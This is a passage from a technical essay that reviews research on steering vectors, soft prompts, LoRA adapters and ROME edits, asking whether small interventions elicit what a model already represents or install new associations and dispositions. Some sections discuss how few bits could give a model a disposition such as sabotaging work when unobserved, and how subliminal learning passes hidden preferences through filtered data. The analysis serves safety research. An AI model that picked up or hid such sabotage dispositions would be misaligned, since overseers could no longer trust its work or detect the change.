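Zhong and Andreas reason that when this training succeeds, "the randomly initialized model can already perform the target task", given a suitable encoding of inputs and outputs. This is the defender's argument applied to a network that has learned nothing. Their result helps the defender by making it more plausible that a pretrained model can carry out many operations that nobody taught it. But it also means that eliciting an operation from a model is not evidence that the model learned it in training.

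Arbitrary associations were much harder for the random layers. Zhong and Andreas generated a random table assigning a number to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers, and trained smaller transformers of hidden size 128 on it. The fully trained transformer memorised 81% of the entries, and the one with random layers memorised 4.5%. Part of the difference is that the random transformer had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored less per parameter (0.41 bits compared with 2.88). Since the random layers could not have contained the table, the trained embeddings had to hold whatever the model memorised.

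According to Zhong and Andreas, Elsayed and colleagues first proposed repurposing a frozen network by transforming its inputs and outputs, as a way to exploit networks that others had trained. The method also works on untrained networks, which suggests a control for claims about what a model represents. If the same intervention succeeds on an untrained copy, its success is not evidence of what the model learned. Some of the earlier evidence passes this test. Prefixes that extracted linguistic properties from GPT-2 mostly failed when its weights were random, and constant vectors could not make OLMo-2 answer science questions until it had been trained on enough text.

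### A check before the intervention

A defender could also make the assumption refutable by predicting what an intervention will be able to do before making it. Gröger and colleagues did this with six rules that assign one of three answers to a list of up to twelve made-up words. They fitted a linear readout, a classifier that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, to four small, unmodified open models. Separately, they trained a constant vector per layer to make the model follow each rule. The table gives the range of accuracy on new inputs across the four models. Guessing would score 0.33.

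| Rule | Constant vectors | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| First letter, through a random table | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Number of words, through a random table | 0.93–1.00 | 0.87–0.97 |
| Number of words, modulo 3 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.77–0.93 |
| Number of letters, modulo 3 | 0.31–0.35 | 0.34–0.36 |
| Number of vowels, modulo 3 | 0.36–0.40 | 0.34–0.40 |
| Random answers, no rule | 0.33–0.38 | 0.33–0.35 |

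Constant vectors that learned a rule the readout could not recover would have counted against the assumption, but none did so in any of the 24 combinations of rule and model. Gröger and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the two accuracies, which is less impressive than it looks because nearly every result is close to either chance or perfect, and two such clusters produce a high correlation almost automatically.

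The researchers conclude that a constant vector brings out what the model already represents. Their experiment supports this well for features but shows the opposite for associations. For the first-letter rule, they made up a random table pairing letters with answers, and the constant vectors learned it perfectly. The readout also scored perfectly, but it learned the table from its labelled examples. Its score shows that the hidden state carries the first letter, but not that the model connected any letter with any answer.

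A vector's failure to learn a rule is weaker evidence than a success. In one experiment, Gröger and colleagues used the number of words modulo 3 as a control, and constant vectors did no better than always giving the most common answer. With 10,000 training inputs and a different format, constant vectors learned the same rule.

Agreement between training runs is also not a reliable check of whether the model already represented something. Gröger and colleagues found that at the worst point on the straight line between two independently trained vectors, the model kept a median of 99% of the improvement. But the figure was still 94% for an arbitrary lookup table, for which the model cannot already have had a direction.

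### Separating the lookup from the table

It may seem impossible for a vector that is the same for every input to store a table, since the table's answers depend on the input. A small example shows how it can. Suppose the frozen network has one unit for each combination of a letter $k$ and a word $j$, with output

$$u_{kj} = \max(0,\; [x = k] + s_{kj} - 1),$$

where $[x = k]$ is 1 if the input starts with $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the added vector. A unit is active only if the input has its letter and the vector has a 1 in its place. Let the letters be A and B and the words "red" and "blue". To store the table A–red, B–blue, set

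$$s = (s_{A,\text{red}},\, s_{A,\text{blue}},\, s_{B,\text{red}},\, s_{B,\text{blue}}) = (1, 0, 0, 1).$$

For an input that starts with A, the four sums are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so only the unit for A and "red" is active. For B, only the unit for B and "blue" is active. Changing $s$ to $(0,1,1,0)$ pairs A with "blue" and B with "red" instead, and with $s$ at zero, no unit is ever active. The vector stores the pairings, and the frozen network looks them up. The network has units for both A–red and A–blue, so if having a unit for a pairing counts as representing it, the network already represented both.

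Real models are unlikely to have a separate unit for every combination, but Gröger and colleagues found a similar division of labour in them. They trained 24 sets of constant vectors, each on a different random table with the same 50 keys, and averaged them. Averaging should preserve what the sets have in common and largely cancel the individual entries. They froze this average in the model and trained a second set of vectors on a new table. The average can be called the lookup vector and the second set the content vector, though each consists of one vector per layer. The table shows what 10 models wrote when given one or both vectors.

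| Added to the frozen model | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Content vector only | Ordinary text, as if unchanged |
| Lookup vector only | An invented entry in 98% of answers |
| Lookup vector and another table's content vector | An entry from that other table in 99% |
| Lookup vector averaged over 24 other tables, and the content vector | The right entry in 77% |
| Vector for the reverse lookup, from word to key, and the content vector | The right entry in 0% |

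An invented entry could mean only that the lookup vector makes the model answer with a single word. The combinations are better evidence of a lookup, because with them the model's answers depend on both the key in the input and the table in the content vector. It is less surprising that the content vector does nothing alone, since the researchers trained it with the lookup vector in place. The 77% is more informative, because the content and lookup vectors in that test had not been trained together. The figure ranged from 34% in SmolLM2-1.7B to at least 99% in every Llama model, so the two parts do not separate equally well in all models.

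The model adds both vectors to the same hidden states, so their sum is also one constant vector per layer. A single intervention can therefore both elicit and install. Part of it switches on a lookup that the frozen layers carry out, and the rest stores entries that the model never had (about 200 at most, on average). This refutes the assumption for associations even with constant vectors, where it seemed safest.

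### A vector that predicts a random network

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried a steering vector on a function with far too many inputs to list in a lookup table. The function was a small network with random weights. It takes four whole numbers from −50 to 50, passes them through two layers of 16 units and produces four outputs, which the researchers rescaled and rounded. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, had to predict those outputs.

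The unmodified model could not do this at all, and only 3 of its 3,000 answers even consisted of four whole numbers. With 128 worked examples in the prompt, its predictions were still worse than always guessing the average. Dubiński and colleagues then trained one vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 examples, and added it at a single layer and only at the last token of the prompt. They measured accuracy by

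$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions $\hat y_i$ and 0 for always guessing the average $\bar y$.

*Beyond Owls* mainly studies subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by a teacher model. The teacher here was the same language model after LoRA fine-tuning on the task. The table compares all of them with a linear fit to the four input numbers.

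| Predictor | New whole numbers | Numbers halfway between | Whole numbers spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Steering vector | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| Student | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Teacher | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The vector cannot have worked by memorising examples, because it was trained on fewer than 0.05% of the about 104 million possible inputs. It also captured more than the linear trend. The function was a network the researchers chose at random, so the model could not have learned it in pretraining. Yet Gröger and colleagues count a capacity as already present if a constant vector produces it on new inputs. To the extent that the steering vector succeeded, their definition implies that Qwen could predict the network before it existed.

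A defender of the claim can answer that the vector produced only a rough fit. The random network is smooth, so a model that had learned it should do nearly as well between the training points, but there the vector's $R^2$ fell below the linear fit's. When the same numbers were written as words, the vector's predictions were worse than guessing the average. The drop between training points is slightly weaker evidence of a poor fit than it looks, because the teacher's accuracy fell too and the vector's mean absolute error stayed marginally below the linear fit's (4.45 compared with 4.48). The low $R^2$ therefore reflects some large errors more than a general failure.

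Poor generalisation does not show that an ability is new, either. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a vector for counting letters, which the model could already do in 27% of cases, and this vector was just as narrow. Accuracy rose to 49% on counts from 0 to 10, the range used in training, but was zero on counts from 11 to 15.

It would help to compare the vector with a linear readout of the language model's own hidden state, which may carry much richer features than the four raw numbers. If that readout also reached 0.39, the vector might be doing little more than regression on existing features, but the coefficients of that regression would still be new. Similarly, a sum of sine waves can approximate almost any curve, but that doesn't mean the curve was already in the sine waves. The vector is best described as a rough new function built from old features. The evidence for it is thin,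 since Dubiński and colleagues report a steering vector for only one of their three random networks, the one on which subliminal learning worked best.

### The model supplies the operation and the intervention the content

These results suggest a position between the two sides. The model's output can be written as $F(x, c)$, where $x$ is the input, $c$ is set by the intervention, and $F$ is fixed by pretraining. An association or function can be new, but only if the frozen network can produce it from some value of $c$. ROME and the random word lists both fit this description. ROME, for example, writes a value that later layers turn into "Rome". If trained constant vectors made a model count vowels when its hidden states had contained no information about the count, that would be evidence against this position.

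The most serious objection is that there may be no sharp line between operation and content. A processor supplies a computer's operations and a program is only data, but a new program can give the computer a new ability. In Hsu and Lai's random transformer, the network contributes only weighted averaging and the prompt contains the whole function. Their theorem holds even when the embedding and decoding maps are also random. In Zhong and Andreas's work on modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, so that addition became adding angles. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding, accuracy on new sums was 0.4%. Part of the algorithm was evidently in the embeddings, which the position would classify as content.

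The position can survive this objection if it is limited to particular models. Researchers can measure how much a frozen network leaves to the intervention, and the pretrained models in Gröger and colleagues' experiment did not behave like general-purpose computers. With constant vectors, they learned arbitrary tables but could not learn to count letters or vowels.

Another objection is that the position may hold only for constant vectors. On the vowel rule, constant vectors scored 0.36 and 0.37 on two of the models, while LoRA adapters scored 0.48 and 0.43 at rank 8, and 0.52 and 0.55 at rank 64. The adapters' scores are low, but above chance on a rule the linear readout could not recover. An adapter can respond to a combination of inputs that no existing unit measures, so it can supply part of an operation as well as content. However, the adapters covered every matrix in the model, and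 the experiment does not show whether one rank-one update could do the same.

The position also doesn't directly settle whether dispositions count as already represented. A tendency to cheat when nobody is checking might be like the lookup, an operation the model already has and a vector merely switches on. It might instead be closer to a table entry, a new link between a kind of situation and a kind of response.

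## How much a small intervention can hold, and how little a disposition needs

A simpler argument for the latent-direction assumption is that an intervention with few parameters cannot store anything new. This argument has some force for long lists of facts but very little for dispositions, because specifying a disposition can take less information than specifying two random words.

### The room in one vector

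An intervention with $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible settings, so it can produce at most $2^b$ different outcomes. To be able to install any one of $M$ alternatives, it needs at least $\log_2 M$ bits.

Llama 3.1 8B has input vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At 16 bits per number, one vector has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary carries $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 16.97$ bits. Kuratov and colleagues combine these quantities into an upper limit on the number of random tokens $L$ that one vector could specify:

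$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|} = \frac{4{,}096 \times 16}{16.97} \approx 3{,}862,$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector, $b$ is now the number of bits per entry, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. When they trained single vectors to make the model reproduce lists of random words, the longest list had 792 tokens. That many tokens can carry at most about 13,400 bits, a fifth of what the vector could nominally hold.

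The real amount was smaller still, because the lists consisted of dictionary words, many of which the tokenizer splits into several pieces, and the later pieces are easier to predict than the first. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that this may slightly inflate the capacity they measured in tokens. They also measured the information in bits, and found that a vector supplied 4,541 bits on average, or about 1.1 bits for each of its 4,096 numbers.

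| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision | 65,536 |
| 792 random tokens, at most | 13,400 |
| Average measured for one vector on random word lists | 4,541 |
| Ten words drawn from a list of 100,000 | 166 |
| One disposition out of a million | 20 |

The number of parameters therefore gives only a loose upper limit on how much an intervention can hold. The usable share of that capacity depends on the frozen model. Among the Pythia models, for example, the larger ones used a smaller share of their vectors' nominal capacity.

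### Table entries and the rank of an adapter

Facts use up capacity one at a time. Gröger and colleagues trained one constant vector per layer on tables of arbitrary pairs of keys and values, then counted how many entries the models got right. These are averages over 18 models:

| Entries in the table | Entries answered correctly | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 99% |
| 250 | 205 | 82% |
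| 300 | 216 | 72% |
| 400 | 185 | 46% |
| 500 | 115 | 23% |

The vectors did worse on the largest tables than on much smaller ones, presumably because the entries interfered with each other when they were all trained at once. A developer would fail to install 500 unrelated facts with constant vectors, at least with this training method.

A rank-one LoRA adapter answered 95.0% of the table's 500 entries correctly, and a rank-64 adapter, with 64 times as many parameters, answered 94.9%. A rank-one adapter can therefore learn hundreds of facts. The table is too short to show either adapter's capacity limit, and a much longer one might reveal a difference between them.

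Rank is a poor measure of an adapter's capacity partly because it describes each matrix separately and omits how many the adapter changes. Gröger and colleagues adapted every linear projection, which in Qwen2.5-1.5B means seven matrices in each of 28 layers. A rank-one adapter therefore consists of 196 updates, each with its own multiplier $v \cdot h$. Even if each multiplier could only be 0 or 1, there would be $2^{196}$ possible patterns, far more than needed to distinguish 500 keys. A ROME edit also has rank one, but it changes a single matrix and installs a single fact.

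Rank also doesn't measure whether the intervention can respond to the input. A constant vector is the same for every input, so the frozen layers have to match each key with its entry. When a trained adapter added only the constant part of its update, it kept 76% of its improvement on a table of 100 entries, but only 14% on a table of 500. On the longer table, most of the content was evidently in the part of the update that varied with the input.

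A higher rank seems to help more when the adapter has to supply part of a computation. On the vowel-counting rule, for example, rank 64 did somewhat better than rank 8.

Constant vectors have also been trained on real documents, which are less tidy than tables. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, constant vectors trained on a passage recovered 56% of the improvement that a model gets from having the passage in its prompt, compared with 61% for LoRA adapters. On CoQA, where the questions form a conversation, the vectors recovered 13% and the adapters 17%. Gröger and colleagues note that the documents contain more than a constant vector can store. But the adapters did only slightly better, so storage is probably not the main obstacle.

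### What new facts cost the rest of the model

Training an adapter on new facts can damage the model even when the adapter has room for them. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained adapters on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with varying amounts of new knowledge. They got the best results by mixing new facts with facts the model could already recall, but even then the model did worse on question-answering benchmarks unrelated to the training. When the training data favoured certain entities, the model tended to fall back on a few overrepresented answers. It also became more confident and rarely declined to answer.

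The practical limit is therefore how much damage a developer will accept, and that damage depends on the mix of training data as well as the number of facts. The test in which a rank-one adapter produced 475 correct table entries counted only those entries and did not measure the damage.

Interventions that bring out something the model already represents can be much less disruptive. When Gröger and colleagues trained constant vectors, each on one of 17 tasks, accuracy on the trained task rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Accuracy on the other 16 tasks fell by 0.4 points, the same as with a random vector of equal length. This is consistent with most of the damage coming from storing new content, though the two studies used different methods and measures of harm.

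### The price of a disposition

Suppose a model can describe a million dispositions, such as flattering the user or sabotaging work when nobody is checking. Choosing one of them takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$ bits. The million is illustrative, but the estimate changes slowly with the number of dispositions, and choosing from a billion would take about 30 bits. The 4,541 bits that one vector supplied in the text experiments would be enough for more than 200 choices from a million.

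This makes it hard to block dispositions by shrinking the intervention. If a developer could restrict a fine-tune to 100 bits, it couldn't store a list of ten random words, which needs 166 bits, but it would still have five times the bits needed to choose a disposition. Even a single 16-bit number has 65,536 settings, although the frozen model would have to respond to them in usefully different ways.

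Gröger and colleagues provide real examples of dispositions that take little information to specify. They defined 75 behaviours by short instructions, such as to "answer with fawning, excessive flattery of the asker", and included conspiratorial and passive-aggressive styles. Naming one behaviour on this list takes just over six bits. The researchers trained constant vectors to produce each behaviour without the instruction, and all 14 models in the comparison learned all 75.

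Dispositions can also need few training examples. In a separate test on four models, Gröger and colleagues trained constant vectors on traits such as talking like a pirate. Training on 8 examples produced 59% of the improvement gained from 80, and training on 32 produced 83%. The test questions were not in the training data, so memorisation alone does not explain the improvement. By contrast, after training on 8 of the 26 entries in a lookup table, the models correctly answered 28% of the questions about those entries and 0.1% of the questions about the rest. A few examples of pirate speech are evidence of how to answer every other question, whereas a table entry pairing "B" with "lamp" gives no information about what goes with "C".

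A defender of the amplification claim has a strong reply. Twenty bits are enough only because the model already has the catalogue of dispositions. "Flatter the user" is a short description for a model that knows what flattery is, but a model that didn't know would need many examples to learn it. On this view, any disposition that a tiny intervention can produce must be one the model already represented.

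The reply is right about the model's features, but a model can describe a disposition without having it. A model that can describe a million dispositions will act on very few of them by default. That ability doesn't determine which one the model will adopt, but a 20-bit intervention can.

Selecting a disposition can take more bits in one model than in another, but this difference does not help the defender when the intervention is a vector with thousands of usable bits. In the Bayesian account of prompting, a model assigns a probability to each possible task, and dispositions can be treated the same way. Selecting a disposition with probability $p$ then takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. If a suspect model gives sabotage a probability of one in eight, selecting it takes 3 bits, and if an innocent model gives it one in a million, selecting it takes about 20. The vector has more than enough bits for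 either, so the developer cannot tell from a successful intervention of that size which of the two models they have.

### Soft-prompt length as a distance

Researchers could instead try to measure the price directly, by finding the smallest intervention that produces a behaviour. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, does this by counting the vectors in a soft prompt. Let $L(M, D, n)$ be the loss of model $M$ on task data $D$ after training a prompt of $n$ vectors, and let $T$ be a loss low enough to count as success. The distance from the model to the behaviour is then

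$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{\, n : L(M, D, n) \le T \,\}.$$

Where no threshold is obvious, Nordby uses the soft-prompt length at which adding another vector no longer makes a meaningful difference. A behaviour that needs only one vector counts as natural to the model, and a behaviour that needs many counts as distant. Nordby prefers soft prompts to LoRA for this purpose because LoRA changes the model's internal operation and might introduce a capability the model lacked.

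The table gives the loss of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on four tasks.

| Task | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one token | 23.5 | 0.177 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating a nine-token phrase | 16.3 | 4.04 | 1.92 | 0.370 | 0.004 |
| Finding a path on a small grid | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.673 | 0.593 | 0.611 |
| Predicting chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

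Four vectors are enough to make a language model repeat one token, since language models commonly have circuits for continuing a repeated pattern. Chess is harder. The loss was still falling at 1,024 vectors, where it reached 0.910, and in an even smaller model it levelled off at about 512 vectors. Yet the models struggled to produce legal moves at any prompt length. Nordby suggests that they had no significant chess ability, and that the longer prompts combined unrelated machinery to imitate surface features such as the format of a move. The models may instead have had some chess ability that the chosen notation could not elicit.

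The lengths are approximate, because Nordby lacked the computing power to train most of the prompts to convergence. On the path-finding task, 64 vectors did slightly worse than 16, but longer training might have reversed this. The path-finding and chess prompts also included a small trained network for each vector, which computed the vector from extra information, such as the chess players' ratings.

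One of Nordby's tests concerns something closer to a disposition. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, predicts ordinary web text slightly worse after being fine-tuned for chat. Prompts of 64 vectors reduced the difference in loss between the chat version and the original from 0.025 to 0.009. The prompted chat model was still more likely than the original to write dialogue, so the prompt had only partly undone the fine-tuning.

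A short distance is weaker evidence that a behaviour is natural to the model than Nordby's interpretation implies. A single vector made Llama 3.1 8B write hundreds of random words, and by this measure writing that list would be as natural to the model as any behaviour can be. The measure makes more sense for behaviours that have to hold across varied inputs, as in Nordby's own tests. Even there, its unit is too coarse for dispositions, because one vector can hold thousands of bits. A disposition that needs 3 bits and one that needs 20 could both have a distance of one.

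### Smaller adapters and hidden preferences

A smaller adapter can even be more likely to pick up a disposition. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tested this with subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's unrelated text. They instructed a teacher to love cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers. They then trained students from the same base model on 25,800 of these sequences. Students named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with a rank-one adapter.

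The preference weakened steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 for all four animals in the study. Nief and colleagues had earlier reported that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, but this peak disappeared when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. For each adapter, they report the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, excluding students whose open-ended answers had become incoherent. The figures therefore compare how strongly each kind of training can transfer a preference, and a typical run might transfer less.

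They attribute the effect to regularisation, meaning any restriction on how freely training can fit the data. If they are right, restrictions other than low rank should also work. Rank-256 adapters trained on 10,000 sequences transferred almost no preference. With a penalty on large weights, adapters of the same rank transferred it at least about as strongly as unpenalised rank-8 adapters. Using more distinct sequences also strengthened the preference, but repeating a small set did not have the same effect.

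Low-rank adapters also transferred preferences more strongly than full fine-tuning in two related settings. In the first, the teacher answered ordinary questions, and the researchers used rules and a language-model judge to filter out answers that referred to the teacher's preference, although subtle traces remained. In the second, they selected training pairs from an existing dataset by how well the preference explained them. But among the adapters, rank had a milder effect, and hardly any effect for some preferences.

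These results fit the view that a small edit is enough to instil a disposition. A student whose weights can change freely can learn the number sequences in many ways that have nothing to do with cats. When the weight change is tightly restricted, training favours simple solutions, and adopting the teacher's preference may be one of the simplest changes that makes the teacher's numbers more likely. A defender of the amplification claim can point out that the preference was already available to the model, since the teacher needed only an instruction to adopt it. But the student never saw that instruction, and the rank-one adapter still gave it a strong preference for cats.

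Feng and colleagues suggest that the best degree of restriction for transferring a disposition depends on how complex the disposition is. A love of cats is about as simple as a disposition can be. Sabotaging work only when nobody is checking is more complex, because it combines a condition with a behaviour, and a rank-one adapter might not learn it as readily.

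## Whether an edited model knows the fact it repeats

A defender of the latent-direction assumption can accept that ROME makes a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but deny that the model knows this. On this view, a rank-one edit gives the model a new output but no new knowledge, much as a singer can learn a song in a language they don't speak.

The usual test for knowledge does not settle the matter. According to *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), researchers typically count a fact as encoded if the model predicts the right object for various queries about the subject and the relation. ROME edits mostly pass, because they carry over to paraphrases. But a model that knows a fact should be able to do more with it than complete a sentence. One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. A model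 that knew this new "fact" should pass all of these tests:

| Test | Example | Answer that fits the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Darrieux grew up speaking | English |
| Negation | The mother tongue of Darrieux is not | Anything but English |
| True or false | The mother tongue of Darrieux is English | True |
| Reverse direction | Name a French actress whose mother tongue was English | Darrieux |
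| Two steps | In which country did Darrieux's mother tongue originate? | England |
| Challenge | Are you sure? She was French | Still English |

### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested edited versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on negation and true-or-false judgement. They used nine editing methods that build on ROME, including MEMIT and the more recent AlphaEdit, and made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100.

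For the negation test, they made each edit in a positive form ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English") and a negative form ("is not English"). They then tested both edited models with prompts ending in "is" and in "is not", and counted how often the model's answer exactly matched "English". The count should be high when the edit and the prompt agree, and low when they don't. These are the percentages for MEMIT on Llama 3:

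| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The last column gives the strongest evidence against the idea that an edited model knows the fact it repeats. Darrieux's mother tongue was French, so "is not English" was already true and the edit should have changed nothing. Yet after edits of this kind on CounterFact, Llama 3 answered the plain question with the answer the edit had ruled out in 76% to 86% of cases, depending on the method. For Qwen2.5, the range was 63% to 82%.

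The second column is harder to interpret because it has no baseline from an unedited model. An unedited model might well complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", which would be correct. But it could also name many other languages, so this is unlikely to explain a figure as high as 69%. Liu and colleagues also report a looser score, which counts how often the model assigns the new object a higher probability than the old one. The missing baseline matters more for this score, since an unedited model that handled negation perfectly would also assign "English" a higher probability than "French" after "is not".

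They write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, which overstates the result. On WikiCounterfact, Llama 3 gave the new object after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time. But even there, negative edits led to the excluded answer in 34% to 56% of cases.

In the true-or-false test, the model was given the edited statement and had to answer with one word, "True" or "False". The scores exclude statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, so an unedited model would score zero. After MEMIT edits from CounterFact, Llama 3 produced the new object 98.2% of the time but judged the statement true only 64.6% of the time. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. On MQuAKE, the figures were 96.7% and 32.8% for Llama 3, and 69.9% and 14.9% for Qwen2.5.

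Liu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that edits exploit shortcuts. But 64.6% is far above zero, and the edits never trained the model to say "True". In those cases the new association affected a judgement whose answer was a different word, and a bare link from "Darrieux" to "English" would not obviously do that. The edit might have made the model readier to accept any claim about her, which a control statement naming German as her mother tongue would help to test. It is also unclear how far the results apply to a single rank-one edit, since each of these models had received 2,000 edits.

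### Why "not" makes so little difference

The two test prompts are identical up to and including "Darrieux", and later words can't affect the hidden state there. The edited matrix therefore receives the same input and adds the same vector whether "is" or "is not" comes next. Any difference in the answer must come from how the frozen layers process the later words. Gradient descent optimized the vector to make "English" more likely, and none of the prompts used in that optimization made "English" a wrong answer.

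*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) used MEMIT to edit two facts about the same subject into GPT-J. The two keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded significantly less often than when the facts were about different subjects. The key identifies the subject but contains almost no information about which fact is being edited.

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which faint noise added to a photograph of a panda makes the classifier output "gibbon". Both methods look for a small change that produces a chosen output, and neither requires the change to work through the meaning of the input. The comparison fits the objective well but doesn't show that edits work like noise. The mention of Loch Lomond after the Liberty Island edit suggests that the inserted value carries much of what the model associates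 with the new object, even if the model then uses it without regard for "not".

### The reverse direction and other names

An edit about the Eiffel Tower also depends on the words "Eiffel Tower" being in the prompt. In informal tests, mostly on GPT-2, a model edited to place the tower in Rome still talked about the Colosseum when the prompt was about Rome and did not name the tower. Prompts about Paris could still lead it to mention the tower as a Paris landmark. After the edit to Darrieux's mother tongue, a prompt that identified her by one of her films instead of her name still got "French".

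This follows from how ROME computes the edit, since a prompt about Rome contains nothing that produces the tower's key. A different name for the same thing doesn't reliably produce its key either. An edit to where cheese comes from had no effect on the French word "fromage" but did affect some other words for cheeses, such as "cheddar". These are single examples, not measured rates. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the same pattern as a sign that ROME changes tokens rather than concepts. But the effect on "cheddar" suggests that an edit spreads to whatever has a similar key, whether or not the concept is the same.

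### Questions that take two steps

He and colleagues tested whether GPT-J could combine a ROME edit with a fact it already had. To say which country contains the world's tallest building, a model has to identify the building as the Burj Khalifa, then place the Burj Khalifa in the United Arab Emirates. Editing the first step to make the Eiffel Tower the tallest building should change the answer to France, while editing the second to put the Burj Khalifa in Spain should change it to Spain. The test had 240 questions with an edited first step and 359 with an edited second step, and the prompts encouraged the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

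| Edited layer | First step edited: that step alone | First step edited: both steps | Second step edited: that step alone | Second step edited: both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

He and colleagues blame three things, one of which is timing. The question about the tallest building never mentions the Burj Khalifa, so the model has to identify the building over several layers. If the edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain is in layer 5, the hidden state has already passed that layer by the time it represents the building, so the edit never takes effect. This is why second-step edits did better in later layers, while first-step edits did better in early ones.

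Edits at later layers work less well when the prompt is reworded. The average cosine similarity between a subject's key in the original prompt and in a rephrased one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, so an edit tuned to the original key has a weaker effect on the rephrased prompt.

The remaining cause is that the edited answer is too strong, so the model may output "Eiffel Tower" even when asked for the country. In a separate analysis of first-step edits, He and colleagues counted how many two-step questions the model got right, then counted again after removing the intermediate answer from the options. Without any edit, the count rose only from 121 to 125. After an edit at layer 5, it rose from 85 to 121. Much of the apparent inability to reason from the new fact was therefore the edited answer outranking the correct one. The original answer also persisted, remaining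 among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases.

To deal with the timing problem, the researchers inserted the same fact into several layers. Average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% with a single edit at layer 5 to 31.6% with six copies. But on CounterFact, the share of similar subjects whose answers stayed correct fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the text became far more repetitive. Some failures of a single edit therefore come from where it is placed, but copying it into several layers does too much damage to be a good remedy.

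### Damage to related facts

A model can also fail to know an edited fact because the edit disrupted related facts. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in a small made-up world where they knew every fact. They arranged 2,048 entities in three rings, each in a different order, and trained a two-layer transformer on statements such as which entity stands two places clockwise of another. For some relations, the training data stated only one direction, so the model had to infer the other. They then used ROME to correct individual facts the model had got wrong.

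| Test | Accuracy before editing | Average change after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Facts seen in training | 94–99% | About −22 points |
| Facts inferred from the opposite direction | 94–99% | About −22 points |
| Two relations combined | 79–94% | −30 to −32 points |

A correction made the model worse. Replacing a right answer with a wrong one did more harm the further apart the two were on the ring. Recall of other facts fell by about 2 points when the two answers were neighbours and by about 67 when they were two places apart.

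The explanation that Nishi and colleagues propose is geometric. The unedited model's hidden states formed rings that matched the order of the entities, so the model could answer questions about any pair from their positions. To measure how far an edit distorted this arrangement, they recorded the distances between all pairs of entities in a matrix, $D_\varnothing$ before the edit and $D_*$ after it, and computed

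$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert_F}.$$

$R$ is zero if every distance stays the same. Accuracy fell more when $R$ was higher, and $R$ accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss. The same thing seems to happen in real models. Llama 3 8B arranges the months of the year in a ring, and 36 false edits about their order, made with MEMIT, distorted the ring. The distortion and the loss of accuracy on a general reasoning benchmark both increased with the distance between the true and false months.

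A two-layer model with thousands of tightly linked facts is probably far more fragile than a large language model. In GPT-2 XL, a single ROME edit did little harm to answers about similar subjects. The damage also seems to depend on the fact being edited. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) made rank-one edits in language models whose knowledge they controlled. Their findings suggest that side effects are most extensive when the subject is linked to many objects or firmly embedded in the model. If so, editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower, the standard example for ROME, would risk extensive side effects.

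### Edits compared with training on documents

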